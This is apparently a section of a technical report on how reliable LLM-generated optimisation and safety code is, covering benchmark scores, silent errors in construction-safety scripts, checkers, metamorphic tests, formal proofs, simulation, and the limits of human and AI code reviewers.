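MIPLIB-NL is a set of 223 problems that experts built from real industrial models in a public library and described in ordinary language. Each problem has between a thousand and a million variables. *Opti-Agent-Bench* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models given extra training for this work had scored 80–95% on earlier, simpler collections but scored 0–5.5% on MIPLIB-NL.

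General models have since done better. *LLMs as Adaptive Meta-Solvers* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested several on MIPLIB-NL, where the program must read its data from separate files, and on NL4Opt, an older collection of short linear problems.

| Model | NL4Opt | MIPLIB-NL |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.2% | 40.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.2% | 39.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.5% | 29.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 95.5% | 28.2% |

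These scores cannot be compared with the feasibility scores in *FrontierOR* because Zhang and colleagues accept an answer only if its objective value is within one part in a million of the reference. They therefore reject a safe schedule that costs 0.01% more than the reference, but can accept code that lacks a safety rule, as in the pump example.

Models may score low on industrial problems more because these combine unfamiliar rules than because they have many variables. *OPT-Engine* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) generated problems of ten standard kinds, such as bin packing and job-shop scheduling, at increasing sizes. When DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.1 wrote code for a solver, their accuracy stayed high or fell only slightly as the problems grew. The main difficulty was writing the constraints correctly.

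Real requests are also less tidy than test questions. Fu and colleagues give the example of a manager at a plant that processes rolls of packaging film. The manager describes the three shifts, the 500-metre limit per shift and the 45 minutes needed to change material, and mentions only at the end that quality inspectors can handle just 200 metres per shift. A model that ignores this tighter limit will produce a schedule that the plant cannot follow.

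The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Peran, Hobor and colleagues, 2026) cites results on 190 retail problems in which several rules interact. With code from DeepSeek-V3.2, the solver found a feasible solution in 91.1% of cases, but the code stated the right problem in only 0.5%. For a version of Claude Opus, the figures were 72.1% and 22.6%. "Feasible" here means that the solution obeys the rules in the generated code, whereas in *FrontierOR* it means that the plan obeys the rules in a separate checker. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise the 91.1% figure even though it is almost no evidence of safety.

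### Scripts for construction safety

The clearest figure for silent errors in safety work comes from code that does calculations rather than scheduling. In *Is Vibe Coding the Future?*, Uddin (2026) studied what might happen if people on a building site asked a language model for their own safety tools. ("Vibe coding" means describing a program in conversation and using the result without studying the code.) Uddin sent 150 requests, written by a language model in the style of safety managers, foremen and workers, to each of Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The subjects included scaffolds, trenches and fall protection, which the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates.

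Of the 450 scripts, 384 (85.3%) ran. Only 16.0% had basic error handling, such as code that catches an invalid input before it causes a crash. Of the scripts that ran, 174 (45.3%) contained a silent error in the safety logic.

One foreman asked for a tool to show whether scaffold planks would hold two people. OSHA requires a scaffold to support at least four times the intended load, so planks for two people with a combined weight of 360 pounds had to hold at least 1,440 pounds. The script compared the 360 pounds directly with a plank strength of 500 pounds and labeled the planks safe. Another script's output allowed entry into a ten-foot-deep trench in a fairly weak type of soil without protection against collapse, which the rules forbid.

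A third script correctly rejected a guardrail that could withstand 500 newtons, but for the wrong reason. It never applied the legal minimum of 890 newtons, and instead compared the rail's strength with the weight of an invented 70-kilogram worker. With a worker of 51 kilograms or less, it would have approved the same rail.

The model whose scripts ran most often also had the most silent errors, so a low crash rate was a poor basis for choosing a model. GPT-4o-mini's scripts ran in 94.7% of cases, and 56.3% of those were wrong. Claude 3.5 Haiku's ran in 68.0%, and 35.3% of those were wrong.

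The style of the request also made a difference. Scripts relied on invented values, such as an assumed soil type, in 64.7% of cases for the safety managers, 82.0% for the foremen and 87.3% for the workers. The models had instructions to fill in missing values so that every script could run. These instructions probably raised all three figures, but they do not explain the differences, because they were the same for all three groups.

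The 45.3% figure is good evidence that silent errors are common when untrained people use cheap models without checks, but it does not estimate the error rate for a specialist who uses a current model to write a maintenance schedule. Uddin chose small models because they power widely used free services, and stronger ones were already available. Another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded the scripts from what it had learned about the regulations in training, without being given their text. Two software developers graded a sample of 90 scripts, and their grades largely matched the model's, but neither developer was a safety specialist.

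### Simple and complex edits to robot programs

Many organisations will ask a model to edit a working program more often than to write a new one. Fares and Herbold (2025), in *Utilizing LLMs for Industrial Process Automation*, tested such edits with a German manufacturer of production systems. The programs were in RAPID, ABB's language for industrial robot arms, which has little public code for models to learn from. The researchers used 1,720 short movement routines and Llama 3.1 70B, a mid-sized model that the company could run on its own computers.

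They asked for three kinds of edit: changing a value such as the speed, adding an intermediate movement, and reversing a whole routine. The model made ten attempts at each edit, and a program with the company's coding rules checked every attempt. These are the results for instructions in English:

| Edit | At least one of ten attempts correct | All ten attempts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Change a value | 99.4% | 74.1% |
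| Add a movement | 92.0% | 39.9% |
| Reverse the routine | 83.7% | 52.9% |

The first column, which Fares and Herbold call "accuracy", applies only to a company that has a reliable checker and lets the model try up to ten times. A company that uses the first attempt has a success rate between the two columns, which for reversing a routine means between 53% and 84%.

The most common errors in reversed routines involved the robot's home position. The company's rules require an extra movement when the arm leaves home but not when it returns, so reversing the order of the steps is not enough. When the instructions were in German, all ten reversals were correct for only 27.7% of routines, compared with 52.9% when they were in English. These were the company's simplest routines, with movements between two points that the arm only passes through.

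### What the scores mean for a real site

Some of the measured failures are errors in the tests. Peran and colleagues cite estimates that between 15% and 54% of the reference answers in common test collections are wrong. The highest figure is for IndustryOR, the set of industrial problems mentioned earlier. If 54% of its answers are wrong, a program that is always right will score only 46%. But GPT-5.5 scored 67% on IndustryOR in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, which is possible only if they used a corrected version of the collection or if the generated programs matched some of its wrong answers. Scores on different versions of a collection are therefore not comparable, and a small difference between two models may be due entirely to wrong reference answers.

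The scores also go out of date quickly. Feasibility in *FrontierOR* rose from 58% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 69% with Claude Fable 5, which came out four months later. The newest of the twelve models dates from 3 August 2026, and later ones may well do better. But a newer model can also do worse. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 34%, compared with 47% for GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out five months earlier. As with OptArgus, an organisation that changes the model has to measure the error rate again.

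How an organisation uses a model may matter more than which model it uses. Feedback from a checker raised feasibility on the hard problems by up to 31 percentage points, nearly three times the gain from switching from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Fable 5 on the full set. A published score for a single attempt will therefore be lower than what an agent with a good checker can achieve. It may still be higher than what a site gets from one request without a checker, because the problem descriptions in *FrontierOR* include nearly every rule and a plant's own requests often will not.

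A low average failure rate can include programs that fail often. With CORAL, nine of the 200 unseen cases ended without a feasible plan. At that rate, a site that made a new plan every day would have about 16 days a year without a feasible one. The failures were not spread evenly across programs. The program for cutting patterns failed on all four of its unseen cases, while many others passed all of theirs. A site has only one or a few programs, so its managers cannot tell from the average over 50 problems whether theirs will fail often or rarely.

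## What tests, simulations and proofs can establish

To assess whether its own program is sound, a site can check the schedules the program produces, test how the code responds to changed inputs, prove that the code can never do certain things, or run it in a simulator. The site can learn more from these methods than from an average failure rate, which does not show whether a particular program is sound.

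### Checking the finished schedule

An independent checker is usually much simpler than the program whose schedules it checks, because it does not have to search. Suppose 20 jobs must share one machine. They can run in about 2.4 billion billion orders, and the scheduling program has to find a good one. The checker receives one order with its start times and needs at most 190 comparisons to confirm that no two jobs overlap.

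In the pump plant, a checker can go through the schedule hour by hour and reject it if more jobs are in progress than there are crews, or if no pump is running. It must also confirm that every job is present at its full length, since an empty schedule would break neither rule. The checker needs only a few lines of code to catch any schedule that stops the cooling. It works whether the scheduling code lacks the pump rule, declares the pump variables wrongly or applies the rule only to the first hour, because it never uses that code.

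If the checker contains every rule and has no faults, every schedule it passes is feasible, and nobody needs to read the scheduling code to establish that. The checker must examine every schedule in its final form, after any rounding or manual changes, and the site must prevent rejected schedules from reaching the plant. The schedule must also contain all the information the checker needs. For example, a list of start times is not enough to check a rule about crew licences.

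A checker cannot guarantee that there will be a schedule to use. If it rejects everything the code produces, the site needs another way to plan the day. The checker also cannot easily determine whether a cheaper schedule exists, because that requires a search.

The checker's rules must come from the specification, not from the generated code. In one case in *ORSMT*, the task is to find the cheapest mix of four tour packages, subject to two capacity limits and two minimum quality levels. A small language model left both quality levels out of its formulas and its code. The cheapest plan was then to offer no packages, at a cost of zero, and a check against those formulas confirmed that this plan was feasible and optimal. With the quality levels restored, the empty plan fails and the cheapest valid plan costs 16,300.

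Shared data can cause the same problem. If the scheduling program and the checker both read a file that lists a third pump as available, although it has been out of use since spring, both will treat the pump as usable.

### Changing an input and watching the answer

Testers can also check the code itself without reading it, by changing an input when they can predict the effect. Suppose the pump program takes as input the number of pumps that must run, normally 1, and a tester changes it to 2. Each pump has to be off for 4 hours, so correct code must report that no schedule satisfies the new rule. The faulty code lacks the rule that would use this number, so it still returns its 6-hour schedule.

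This test also works when the plant has only one crew, where comparing finishing times does not reveal the fault. The correct code reports that no schedule exists, while the faulty code still returns 10 hours.

Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, derived a set of tests for such models from the mathematics of optimization. The tests are based on the role that each number plays in the problem description. Raising a capacity can never make the best plan worse, and raising a requirement can never make it better. If two machines are interchangeable, swapping all their data must leave the best value unchanged. A correct model must pass every test, so a failed test proves that the model does not match the stated roles.

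The tests flagged none of the 326 correct models of short word problems that the researchers tried. A simpler threshold test flagged 54.9% of them. The threshold test changes a limit drastically, for example by cutting a capacity to a thousandth of its value, and flags the model if the value of the best plan moves by less than 5%, on the assumption that the code left the limit out. But shrinking a depot that the best plan doesn't use changes nothing, even in a correct model.

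The 54.9% applies to Li and Hai's own version of rules taken from the ReLoop checking system. In *ORSMT*'s tests on other programs, ReLoop itself flagged only 0.4% of those that matched their formulas and only 9.5% of those that did not.

Li and Hai planted single errors in the correct models to measure how many their tests find. They ran the tests both with and without a separate, complete statement of the rules to refer to.

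| Planted error | Cases | Found with a separate statement of the rules | Found without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint reversed | 849 | 73.3% | 49.6% |
| Constraint left out | 846 | 42.9% | 0.0% |
| Two limits swapped | 693 | 41.4% | 16.5% |
| Cost or profit term left out | 647 | 44.2% | 19.9% |
| Minimising confused with maximising | 326 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| One number multiplied by 10 | 750 | 38.8% | 38.5% |
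| Whole objective doubled | 326 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Superfluous constraint added | 326 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The researchers call the first five rows core errors, and the tests found 56.1% of these with the separate statement. Passing the tests is therefore weak evidence that a model is correct, though failing one is strong evidence that it is wrong.

The row on missing constraints matters most for safety. In 270 of the 846 cases, the separate statement confirmed in advance that the changed input should leave no possible plan, as in the pump test. The tests found the error in all 270. Without the statement they found none, because anything a tester derives from the code also lacks the missing rule. A site must first write its safety rules down separately to catch missing ones this way.

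Li and Hai also prove that tests of this kind cannot detect some errors. One is doubling the whole objective, which is harmless because the same plan remains the best. Another is adding a constraint that never binds in any tested case. By the same reasoning, the tests cannot detect a missing constraint that never binds in those cases, and that omission may be very harmful.

A number that is wrong by a constant factor, such as a duration in the wrong unit, can pass every test that varies one number at a time. Swapping two numbers can still expose the error. Suppose servicing pump A takes 4 hours and servicing pump B takes 5, one service must follow the other, and the code halves whatever figure it reads for pump A. The total should be 9 hours both before and after the two figures are swapped, but the code gives 2 + 5 = 7 hours before and 2.5 + 4 = 6.5 hours after. Because these totals differ,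 a tester can detect the error without knowing the correct total.

These tests complement a comparison of answers, which misses errors that leave the best value unchanged. Among the kinds of planted error that the tests can find in theory, there were 1,321 such errors, and the tests found 40.4% of them.

The false alarm rate of zero depends on knowing each number's role. When a language model extracted the roles from the text, the tests flagged 155 of 562 programs that had returned the right answer. Li and Hai checked all 155 and traced about three quarters to wrongly extracted roles. A person who knows the plant can assign the roles once, and testers can reuse them for every new version of the code.

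The tests also assume that the code finds the best possible plan. A purpose-built search program may return plans that are only good, and these can get slightly worse when capacity is added even if the code has no error. On the researchers' small models, one audit took about 25 solver runs and 0.014 seconds. For a large schedule, each run may take an hour, in which case 25 runs would take about a day.

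### Proving a property for every input

Testing covers only the inputs tried, but a proof can cover every possible input. In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) applied proof to generated programs that control the hot rolling of steel. A heated slab passes through the mill up to 25 times, and before each pass the program chooses how much thickness to remove, how long to wait and how fast to roll. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote and revised the programs using a simulator, and the researchers audited 174 of them.

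They used Z3, a logic solver, which determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical and arithmetical conditions. Let *h(x)* be what the program does with input *x*, and *P* the property to prove. The solver searches for an input such that

*x* is valid, and *P(x, h(x))* is false.

If the solver finds an input that violates the property, that input is a counterexample. If it shows that no such input exists, the property holds for every valid input. Some properties compare two situations, for example that a higher rolling force never leads to a higher speed. To check this, the tool makes two copies of the program, gives them the same inputs except for the force, and has the solver look for a case where the higher force leads to a higher speed.

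Where the tool could not translate a program into logic, it left the property to tests on 207 inputs, 200 of them random.

| Property | Proved | Disproved | Left to tests | Failed the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never rolls the slab thinner than the target | 174 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Never exceeds the reduction limit for one pass | 174 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Never requests a negative reduction | 174 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
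| Thicker slab, larger reduction | 0 | 0 | 174 | 13 |
| Smaller grains in the steel, longer wait | 98 | 0 | 76 | 0 |
| Higher force, lower speed | 45 | 2 | 127 | 0 |
| Speed responds to force or temperature | 0 | 0 | 174 | 92 |

The first three are the safety properties, and the solver proved them for every program, largely because of how the researchers set up the task. Each program receives a list of the reductions that are physically allowed at that moment, and the proof shows that everything on the list satisfies the three properties. The tests checked whether a program always chooses from the list, and the simulator also enforced the list from outside. A plant can copy this arrangement. A short, hand-written component that blocks forbidden actions is much easier to prove correct than 174 different generated programs.

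The proofs cover "every valid input", which includes targets from 5 to 15 mm, for example, but not a 2 mm target. They apply only to runs that finish without a crash.

When Siboni and colleagues ran their audit tools on all 174 programs, they found five faults in the tools themselves. Two of these made 22 programs wrongly appear to break rules, because the test inputs did not match those of the simulated mill. False alarms waste time, but false proofs are more dangerous because they give people a reason to stop looking. When the translator could not handle an assignment, it kept the variable's old value. For the best-performing program, the solver therefore treated the reduction as fixed at 0 and "proved" that a thicker slab never gets a smaller reduction. The real program requests a reduction of 2.0 mm at a thickness of 7.00 mm but only 0.7 mm at 7.05 mm. The tool had produced such proofs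 for 63 programs.

A mistake in the researchers' formulation of the waiting-time property made the solver compare a formula with itself, so it reported the property as proved for all 174 programs. With the mistake corrected, it proves the property for 98 of them. Even after the repairs, the best program passed the audit on slab thickness because none of the 207 test inputs happened to trigger the violation. An organisation that relies on proof tools should therefore regularly test them on programs with known faults.

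### Comparing the formulas with the code

Proof can also establish whether code matches the formulas it should implement. *ORSMT* translates both into the same formal notation and has a logic solver search for a plan that one allows and the other forbids. If no such plan exists, the code and the formulas describe the same set of feasible plans. A further search checks whether they rank those plans in the same order.

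In one worked case, a factory makes toy boats, planes, trains and trucks. The formulas required at least as many planes as boats, but the code required at least as many boats as planes. Both returned a best value of 623, which matched the reference answer, and ReLoop accepted the code with full confidence. The best plan was to make 89 trains and nothing else, which satisfies both versions of the rule, so the error did not change the best value. The solver exposed the error with two small plans: one plane, which only the formulas allow, and one boat and one train, which only the code allows.

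The comparison covers only one set of data at a time. With a single crew, the pump program allows exactly the same schedules with or without its safety rule. The comparison would correctly show that the two versions match, but they would no longer match once the plant took on a second crew. The site has to repeat the comparison whenever the data change.

Problem size limits the method in practice. With ten seconds per problem, *ORSMT* reached a decision on 2,793 of 2,799 problems with fewer than 100 constraints, but on only 4 of 14 with 1,000 or more. The large cases in *FrontierOR* typically have about 18,000 constraints. Leaving out constraints unconnected to the rule being checked made checks on large *FrontierOR* models 28 to 29 times as fast, but this helps less when most jobs compete for the same crews and machines. The method also works only with formulas that use sums and fixed multiples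 of the variables, and it needs a solver model to compare them with, which a purpose-built algorithm that does its own searching doesn't have.

A site can have an ordinary program build the code from the formulas instead of comparing the two. *ORSMT* did this, then added rounds of revision and selection. Across 18,204 outputs from older Qwen models, the share in which formulas and code matched rose from 43.2% to 88.2%. The share that matched and also gave the right answer rose only from 25.2% to 40.2%, so more than half of the final matching pairs gave a wrong answer. Building code this way can spare a reviewer from comparing it with the formulas line by line, but somebody still has to compare the formulas with the specification.

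### Agreement as a guide to what people should review

A site that generates many programs may not have enough reviewers to study them all equally closely. *VERISIMPL* (Abdul Rahman, Andrade Cuellar and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to sort them. Its system, VeriSimpl, turns each program into a series of small questions and checks whether a language model, working from the original description, gives the same answers as the solver.

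1. For each constraint, the solver constructs one plan inside the limit, one exactly on it and one just outside it. The language model has to judge whether the description allows each plan.
2. The system takes the program's best plan and hides one value, such as the total profit. The language model has to work out the missing value.
3. It then hides all the values, so the language model has to solve the whole problem.

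In one example, a program mistakenly divided a storage capacity of 200,000 by 10,000, so it allowed only 20 units. The solver therefore returned a stock of 21 as an example of a forbidden plan. The language model could easily determine from the description that 21 units would fit, and this disagreement exposed the error.

If all the answers agree, the system reports high confidence. *Precision* is the share of high-confidence programs that are correct. *Coverage* is the share of all correct programs that receive high confidence.

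| Language model | All programs: share right | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.5% | 91.5% | 34.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.8% | 78.5% | 23.0% |

With GPT-4o, the signal separated correct programs from incorrect ones fairly well. With DeepSeek-R1, high-confidence programs were only slightly more likely to be correct than the others. These results are averages over four collections of problems, weighted equally even though one has 17 problems and another has 269. On the 96 industrial problems, GPT-4o's percentages work out to 12 high-confidence programs, 10 of them correct. Another 34 correct programs did not have high confidence.

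On these figures, a site could fully review every program without high confidence and give the high-confidence programs a shorter review. It could not safely skip that shorter review, because between about one in twelve and one in five of the high-confidence programs would be wrong. The two language models date from 2024 and January 2025, so a site that uses a newer one would have to measure precision again on its own problems.

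The signal fails when the language model misreads the description in the same way while writing the program and while answering the questions. Abdul Rahman and colleagues give the example of a bus service that needs a certain number of drivers in each four-hour period. Drivers work for eight hours, so the program should calculate how many *start* in each period. They report that the program passed every check even though it calculated how many were present in each period, which allows drivers to leave halfway through a shift.

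In the example, the program's total of 150 drivers is the correct minimum for eight-hour shifts, whereas staffing each period separately would take 290. No one could have found the misreading from the total alone, and the correct total casts some doubt on whether the program contained the error described.

A program for a pet food company left the cost of raw materials out of the profit. In one run of the check, the language model calculated the profit correctly, which exposed the error. In another, the model left out the same cost, so the program passed. A team that repeats the check until the program passes will therefore accept some wrong programs.

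Missing rules are again hard to detect, because the questions about limits come from the constraints in the program and so can't cover a constraint that was left out. The pump error would be found only if one of the sample schedules happened to stop both pumps and the language model noticed.

### What simulation adds

Simulation shows the consequences of a decision over time, which is why the Mars rover team described later uses it before a drive. In the steel study, the proofs covered what a program requests, such as a reduction in thickness, but only the simulator calculated the resulting force and torque, which depend on the physics of the mill. The best program had passed all three safety proofs, yet over 81 simulated cases it exceeded a force or torque limit 13 times, compared with 4 times for a simple hand-written program. The scoring system penalised exceeding a limit but did not forbid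 it, so a program could make up for the penalty by doing well elsewhere.

Simulation also showed that the best program could get stuck. The researchers ran it on 42 unusual cases, and in 5 of them it never finished. In one, it had to roll a 100 mm slab down to 2 mm. When the slab was 5.400015 mm thick, the program could remove at most 3.4 mm in one pass, so the slab was 0.000015 mm too thick to finish in that pass. The finishing rule therefore did not apply, and another rule set a reduction of 0.5 mm. The simulated mill ignores any reduction below 1 mm, so the slab stayed the same thickness and the program repeated the same command until the run ended.

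A site can also use a simulator to choose among programs for each job. When the researchers ran four programs from the same search on every unusual case and kept the best result, only 1 of the 42 cases remained unfinished. This works only where there is time to simulate each job before it starts.

Some programs have to work with software that belongs to other organisations. *OptiLoop* tests a generated planning program by running it briefly with a trusted partner program while the two negotiate shared quantities through price signals. This can catch a program that runs well alone but responds to a price in the wrong direction. In 40 test scenarios, the share of programs with the right objective value rose from 66.0% with local checks to 93.0% with the full system, which also repaired the errors it found and reused lessons from earlier cases. The result holds only for that partner program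 and those negotiation rules, so the test has to be repeated if the partner organisation updates its software.

A simulation's results depend on the model behind it and the cases people choose to run. The scores in the steel study changed with the version of the simulator, so the researchers used the same version for all their runs. A simulator can also leave out what makes a schedule dangerous. If a simulator of the pump plant tracks the crews but not the temperature, the schedule that turns off both pumps will run without errors.

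### Rules that nobody stated

All these methods compare a program or its schedules with something a person has already written down, whether a checker's rules, the expected effect of an input, a property to prove or the contents of a simulator. The description of the reservoir problem from Liu and colleagues left out an essential rule. If nobody has written such a rule down anywhere else, a program that omits it can pass every check in this section.

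None of the eleven formal properties in the steel study required the program to keep making progress. The missing rule was that if at least 1 mm remains and the mill allows a 1 mm pass, the program must request at least 1 mm. The researchers recognised the need for this rule only after watching a program stall. Near misses, old maintenance records and conversations with operators can reveal such rules before a program breaks them.

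Once someone has identified a missing rule, applying it is usually quick. The steel audit took at most 0.24 seconds per program, so the researchers could check all 174 programs against a new property in under a minute. A site with an independent checker can add the rule and run the checker on its saved schedules to see whether the plant has already broken it.

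## What human and AI reviewers catch and miss

A reviewer who knows the plant can notice a missing rule even if nobody has written it down, which no automatic check can do. But reviewers also approve code they have not properly examined. *Overreliance*, also called automation bias, means accepting a machine's output without checking it as much as its reliability warrants. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats overreliance as a usually unintentional behavior rather than a feeling of trust. The opposite mistake, underreliance, includes rejecting correct output.

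### Programmers who checked an agent's code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) observed 36 people as they checked Python code from an AI agent. Six described themselves as beginners in Python, 23 as intermediate and 7 as advanced. Each person did six short tasks, in two rounds of three. They asked the agent to write a function, and could then read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs or question the agent. The code had to pass automatic checks before they could hand it over, and the researchers warned them that these checks covered only basic functionality.

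Each round included one task of each kind, in an order that varied between participants:

- **No defect:** the agent's code was correct and passed the checks.
- **Silent defect:** the code broke a requirement but still passed the checks.
- **Obvious defect:** the code failed the checks, and a comment pointed to the problem.

Participants readily noticed the obvious defects but found and fixed only 28 of the 71 silent ones (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a silent defect, they still rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

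| Task | Silent defect | Found and fixed | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times in each room | Also merges classes that run back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Leaves people out of any further class they attend | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Report each machine's current status | Keeps the first reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Put a waiting list in order | Keeps a person's first listed request instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
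| Merge duplicate labels | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Add up members' charges | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

The task most like scheduling had the lowest success rate, with only one person in twelve fixing the defect. The code merged a class from 9 to 10 and another from 10 to 11 in the same room into a single block from 9 to 11, because a comparison used "less than or equal to" instead of "less than". The machine status defect would also matter in a plant, because a scheduling program could assign work to a machine that has since broken down.

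Participants did something beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 cases, such as running an example or asking the agent to check its own work, but they tested something specific to the task's requirements in only 40. Those tests produced a result that exposed the defect in 35 cases, and participants recognised it in 30 and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects without such a test.

Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal the refund defect, because the total should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not. The largest loss, from 65 cases to 40, came from not testing the right thing. A reviewer of the pump program may therefore do better with the instruction "give it two crews and see whether both pumps are ever off" than with "check the schedule carefully".

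Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. They were also not typing for a larger share of that time, 62% compared with 43%. A log of clicks and keystrokes is therefore poor evidence of a careful review. Eye tracking and heart measurements did not reliably separate good reviews from bad ones either.

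Participants who were more skilled in Python fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Those with more experience of AI agents did no better. The tasks were short and had no real consequences, and one participant said they would have checked more if the task had been serious. A reviewer at a plant may be more careful, but will usually have to check a much longer program.

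### Experts who started from an AI-written review

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an AI-written review helps experienced developers review code. Its 29 developers averaged 11.4 years of programming experience. The researchers planted 48 problems, ranging from duplicated code to faulty logic, in twelve small programs. Developers reviewed the programs with no AI review, with one from ChatGPT (running GPT-4), or with a complete review that listed every planted problem. The researchers wrote the complete reviews themselves but told the developers that they were generated automatically.

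| Starting point | Problems reported, on average | Planted problems found | Average time | Confidence out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI review | 7.7 | 50% | 42 minutes | 3.5 |
| ChatGPT's review | 11.8 | 50% | 56 minutes | 3.7 |
| Complete review | 9.6 | usually 100% | 57 minutes | 3.8 |

With ChatGPT's review, developers reported more problems but found no more of the planted ones. Two outside developers rated the planted problems as the most serious and the additional ones from ChatGPT as the least serious. The differences in time and confidence were not statistically significant, and there was no sign that the review saved time. Even with a complete review, developers had to read each comment and check it against the code.

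ChatGPT's reviews identified 42% of the planted problems on average, so the developers who started from them added few of their own. They kept 89% of its comments and concentrated on the lines it had flagged. As a group, they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for reviews without AI. This narrower focus is especially dangerous when a safety rule is missing, because there is no line for the AI review to flag.

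Tufano and colleagues recommend that people inspect the code themselves before they see the AI's review. This advice is sensible, but their experiment did not test it. The experiment also had only 24 reviews for each starting point and used GPT-4, which is now an old model.

### AI reviewers and real bugs

AI reviewers have improved quickly. For *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) built CRBugBench, a set of 1,800 review tasks based on real bugs. They traced each bug to the change that introduced it. An AI agent then reviewed that change with access to the rest of the program, but without being told there was a bug. It succeeded if the bug was among the first five problems it listed.

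The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs across 1,000 tasks from 98 open-source projects. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, found 47.7%. Claude Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before accepting the change, but only 64.2% of the bugs that people discovered afterwards.

The other 800 tasks came from two large private code collections at one company, where scores fell by up to 25.5%. The changed lines were enough to reveal 46.1% of the bugs in the open-source projects but only 22.8% in the private code, where finding the rest required other files, knowledge of the project or a test run. This difference explained about a fifth of the fall. Yang and colleagues suggest that private code also depends on specialised knowledge that the models did not encounter in training.

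Industrial sites have the same problem, and it may be worse there. If somebody changes the maintenance program to let the disused third pump stand in for pump A, the new lines may be correct as code, and only a person who knows the plant can see the danger. Yang and colleagues recommend giving agents written knowledge about the project but did not measure how much this helps. The private code was for office software, so the 25.5% figure cannot be used to predict results for a power station or a railway.

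Agents usually opened the faulty file but often failed to understand the bug. They opened the file in 95.6% of runs and reported some problem in it in 80.2%, but correctly identified the bug in only 56.2%. They mostly read and searched, and ran code in only 8% of their steps.

In one task, every model approved a faulty condition because a comment in the code and the description of the change both stated the intended behaviour. This mistake is especially likely with generated code, because the model that writes a faulty line often writes the comment above it too. For example, an AI reviewer may take the comment "keep one pump running" as proof that the line below it does so.

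CRBugBench does not measure false alarms. Claude Opus 5 listed about six problems per change, and a person has to work out which are real. As with the OptArgus detector, a site needs to know the false alarm rate on its own code before judging how much work the AI reviewer saves.

Yang and colleagues also calculate that human reviewers and the best agent would together catch 82.1% of the open-source bugs. In about half of the tasks people had caught the bug before accepting the change, and the agent found 64.2% of the remainder:

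50% + 0.642 × 50% = 82.1%.

The people and the agent never worked together, so the calculation assumes that people would catch just as much if they had the agent's list. The results of Tufano and colleagues give reason to doubt that. To get the full benefit, a site should have the person and the agent review the code separately, then combine their findings.

### Bugs that only domain knowledge reveals

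Zietsman (2026) ran three small experiments on what AI reviewers miss when they have only the code. Each experiment used five short functions with one planted bug in each, and each reviewer examined every function five times.

The five bugs in one experiment were textbook mistakes, such as a loop that stops one step too early, and Claude found all of them every time. Another experiment used code that was wrong only by the conventions of a particular field. One function called for aircraft maintenance only when the limits on flying hours and flight cycles had both been reached, although either should be enough. Claude caught this every time, perhaps because the names in the code made the error apparent. It never noticed that another function estimated interest rates by a method the bond market doesn't use. Instead, it raised a different concern and judged the code correct.

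The remaining experiment used a panel of four AI reviewers. The table shows how many times out of five each one found the bug.

| What the function does | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates an aircraft's reserve fuel | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Assigns a time to the correct gas trading day | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Checks the order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
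| Checks a ship's identification number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Calculates an electricity bill | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The fuel function swapped the reserve requirements for jets and piston aircraft. Jets need 30 minutes and piston aircraft need 45, so the code would leave piston aircraft 15 minutes short. In all five runs, Claude missed the error and stated the swapped figures as the official rule. A human reviewer who did not know the rule could easily take that as confirmation that the code was correct.

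Zietsman also wrote an automatic test for each rule, and these tests caught every bug. The comparison is unfair to the AI reviewers, because he knew where the bugs were when he wrote the tests. The panel's 100 reviews also covered only five functions, chosen to be difficult for AI, so the experiments show that such blind spots exist but not how common they are.

Small clues in the code also changed the results. Amazon Q found the gas-day bug in all five runs, but in only two after Zietsman removed an unused line that hinted at it. In an early version of the experiment on trade conventions, each function's description stated the convention, so Claude could compare the code with it. A site can deliberately give an AI reviewer the same help by supplying the written safety rules with the code.

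### When a second model has the same blind spots

Adding a second reviewer helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. For reviewers A and B, the chance that both miss an error is

*P*(A misses) × *P*(B misses, given that A has missed).

If two reviewers each miss 40% of errors and their misses are unrelated, 16% of errors get past both. If they always miss the same errors, 40% get past both and the second review adds nothing. This happened in Zietsman's panel, where Claude and Codex missed the same two bugs out of five. Adding Gemini left one bug that all three missed.

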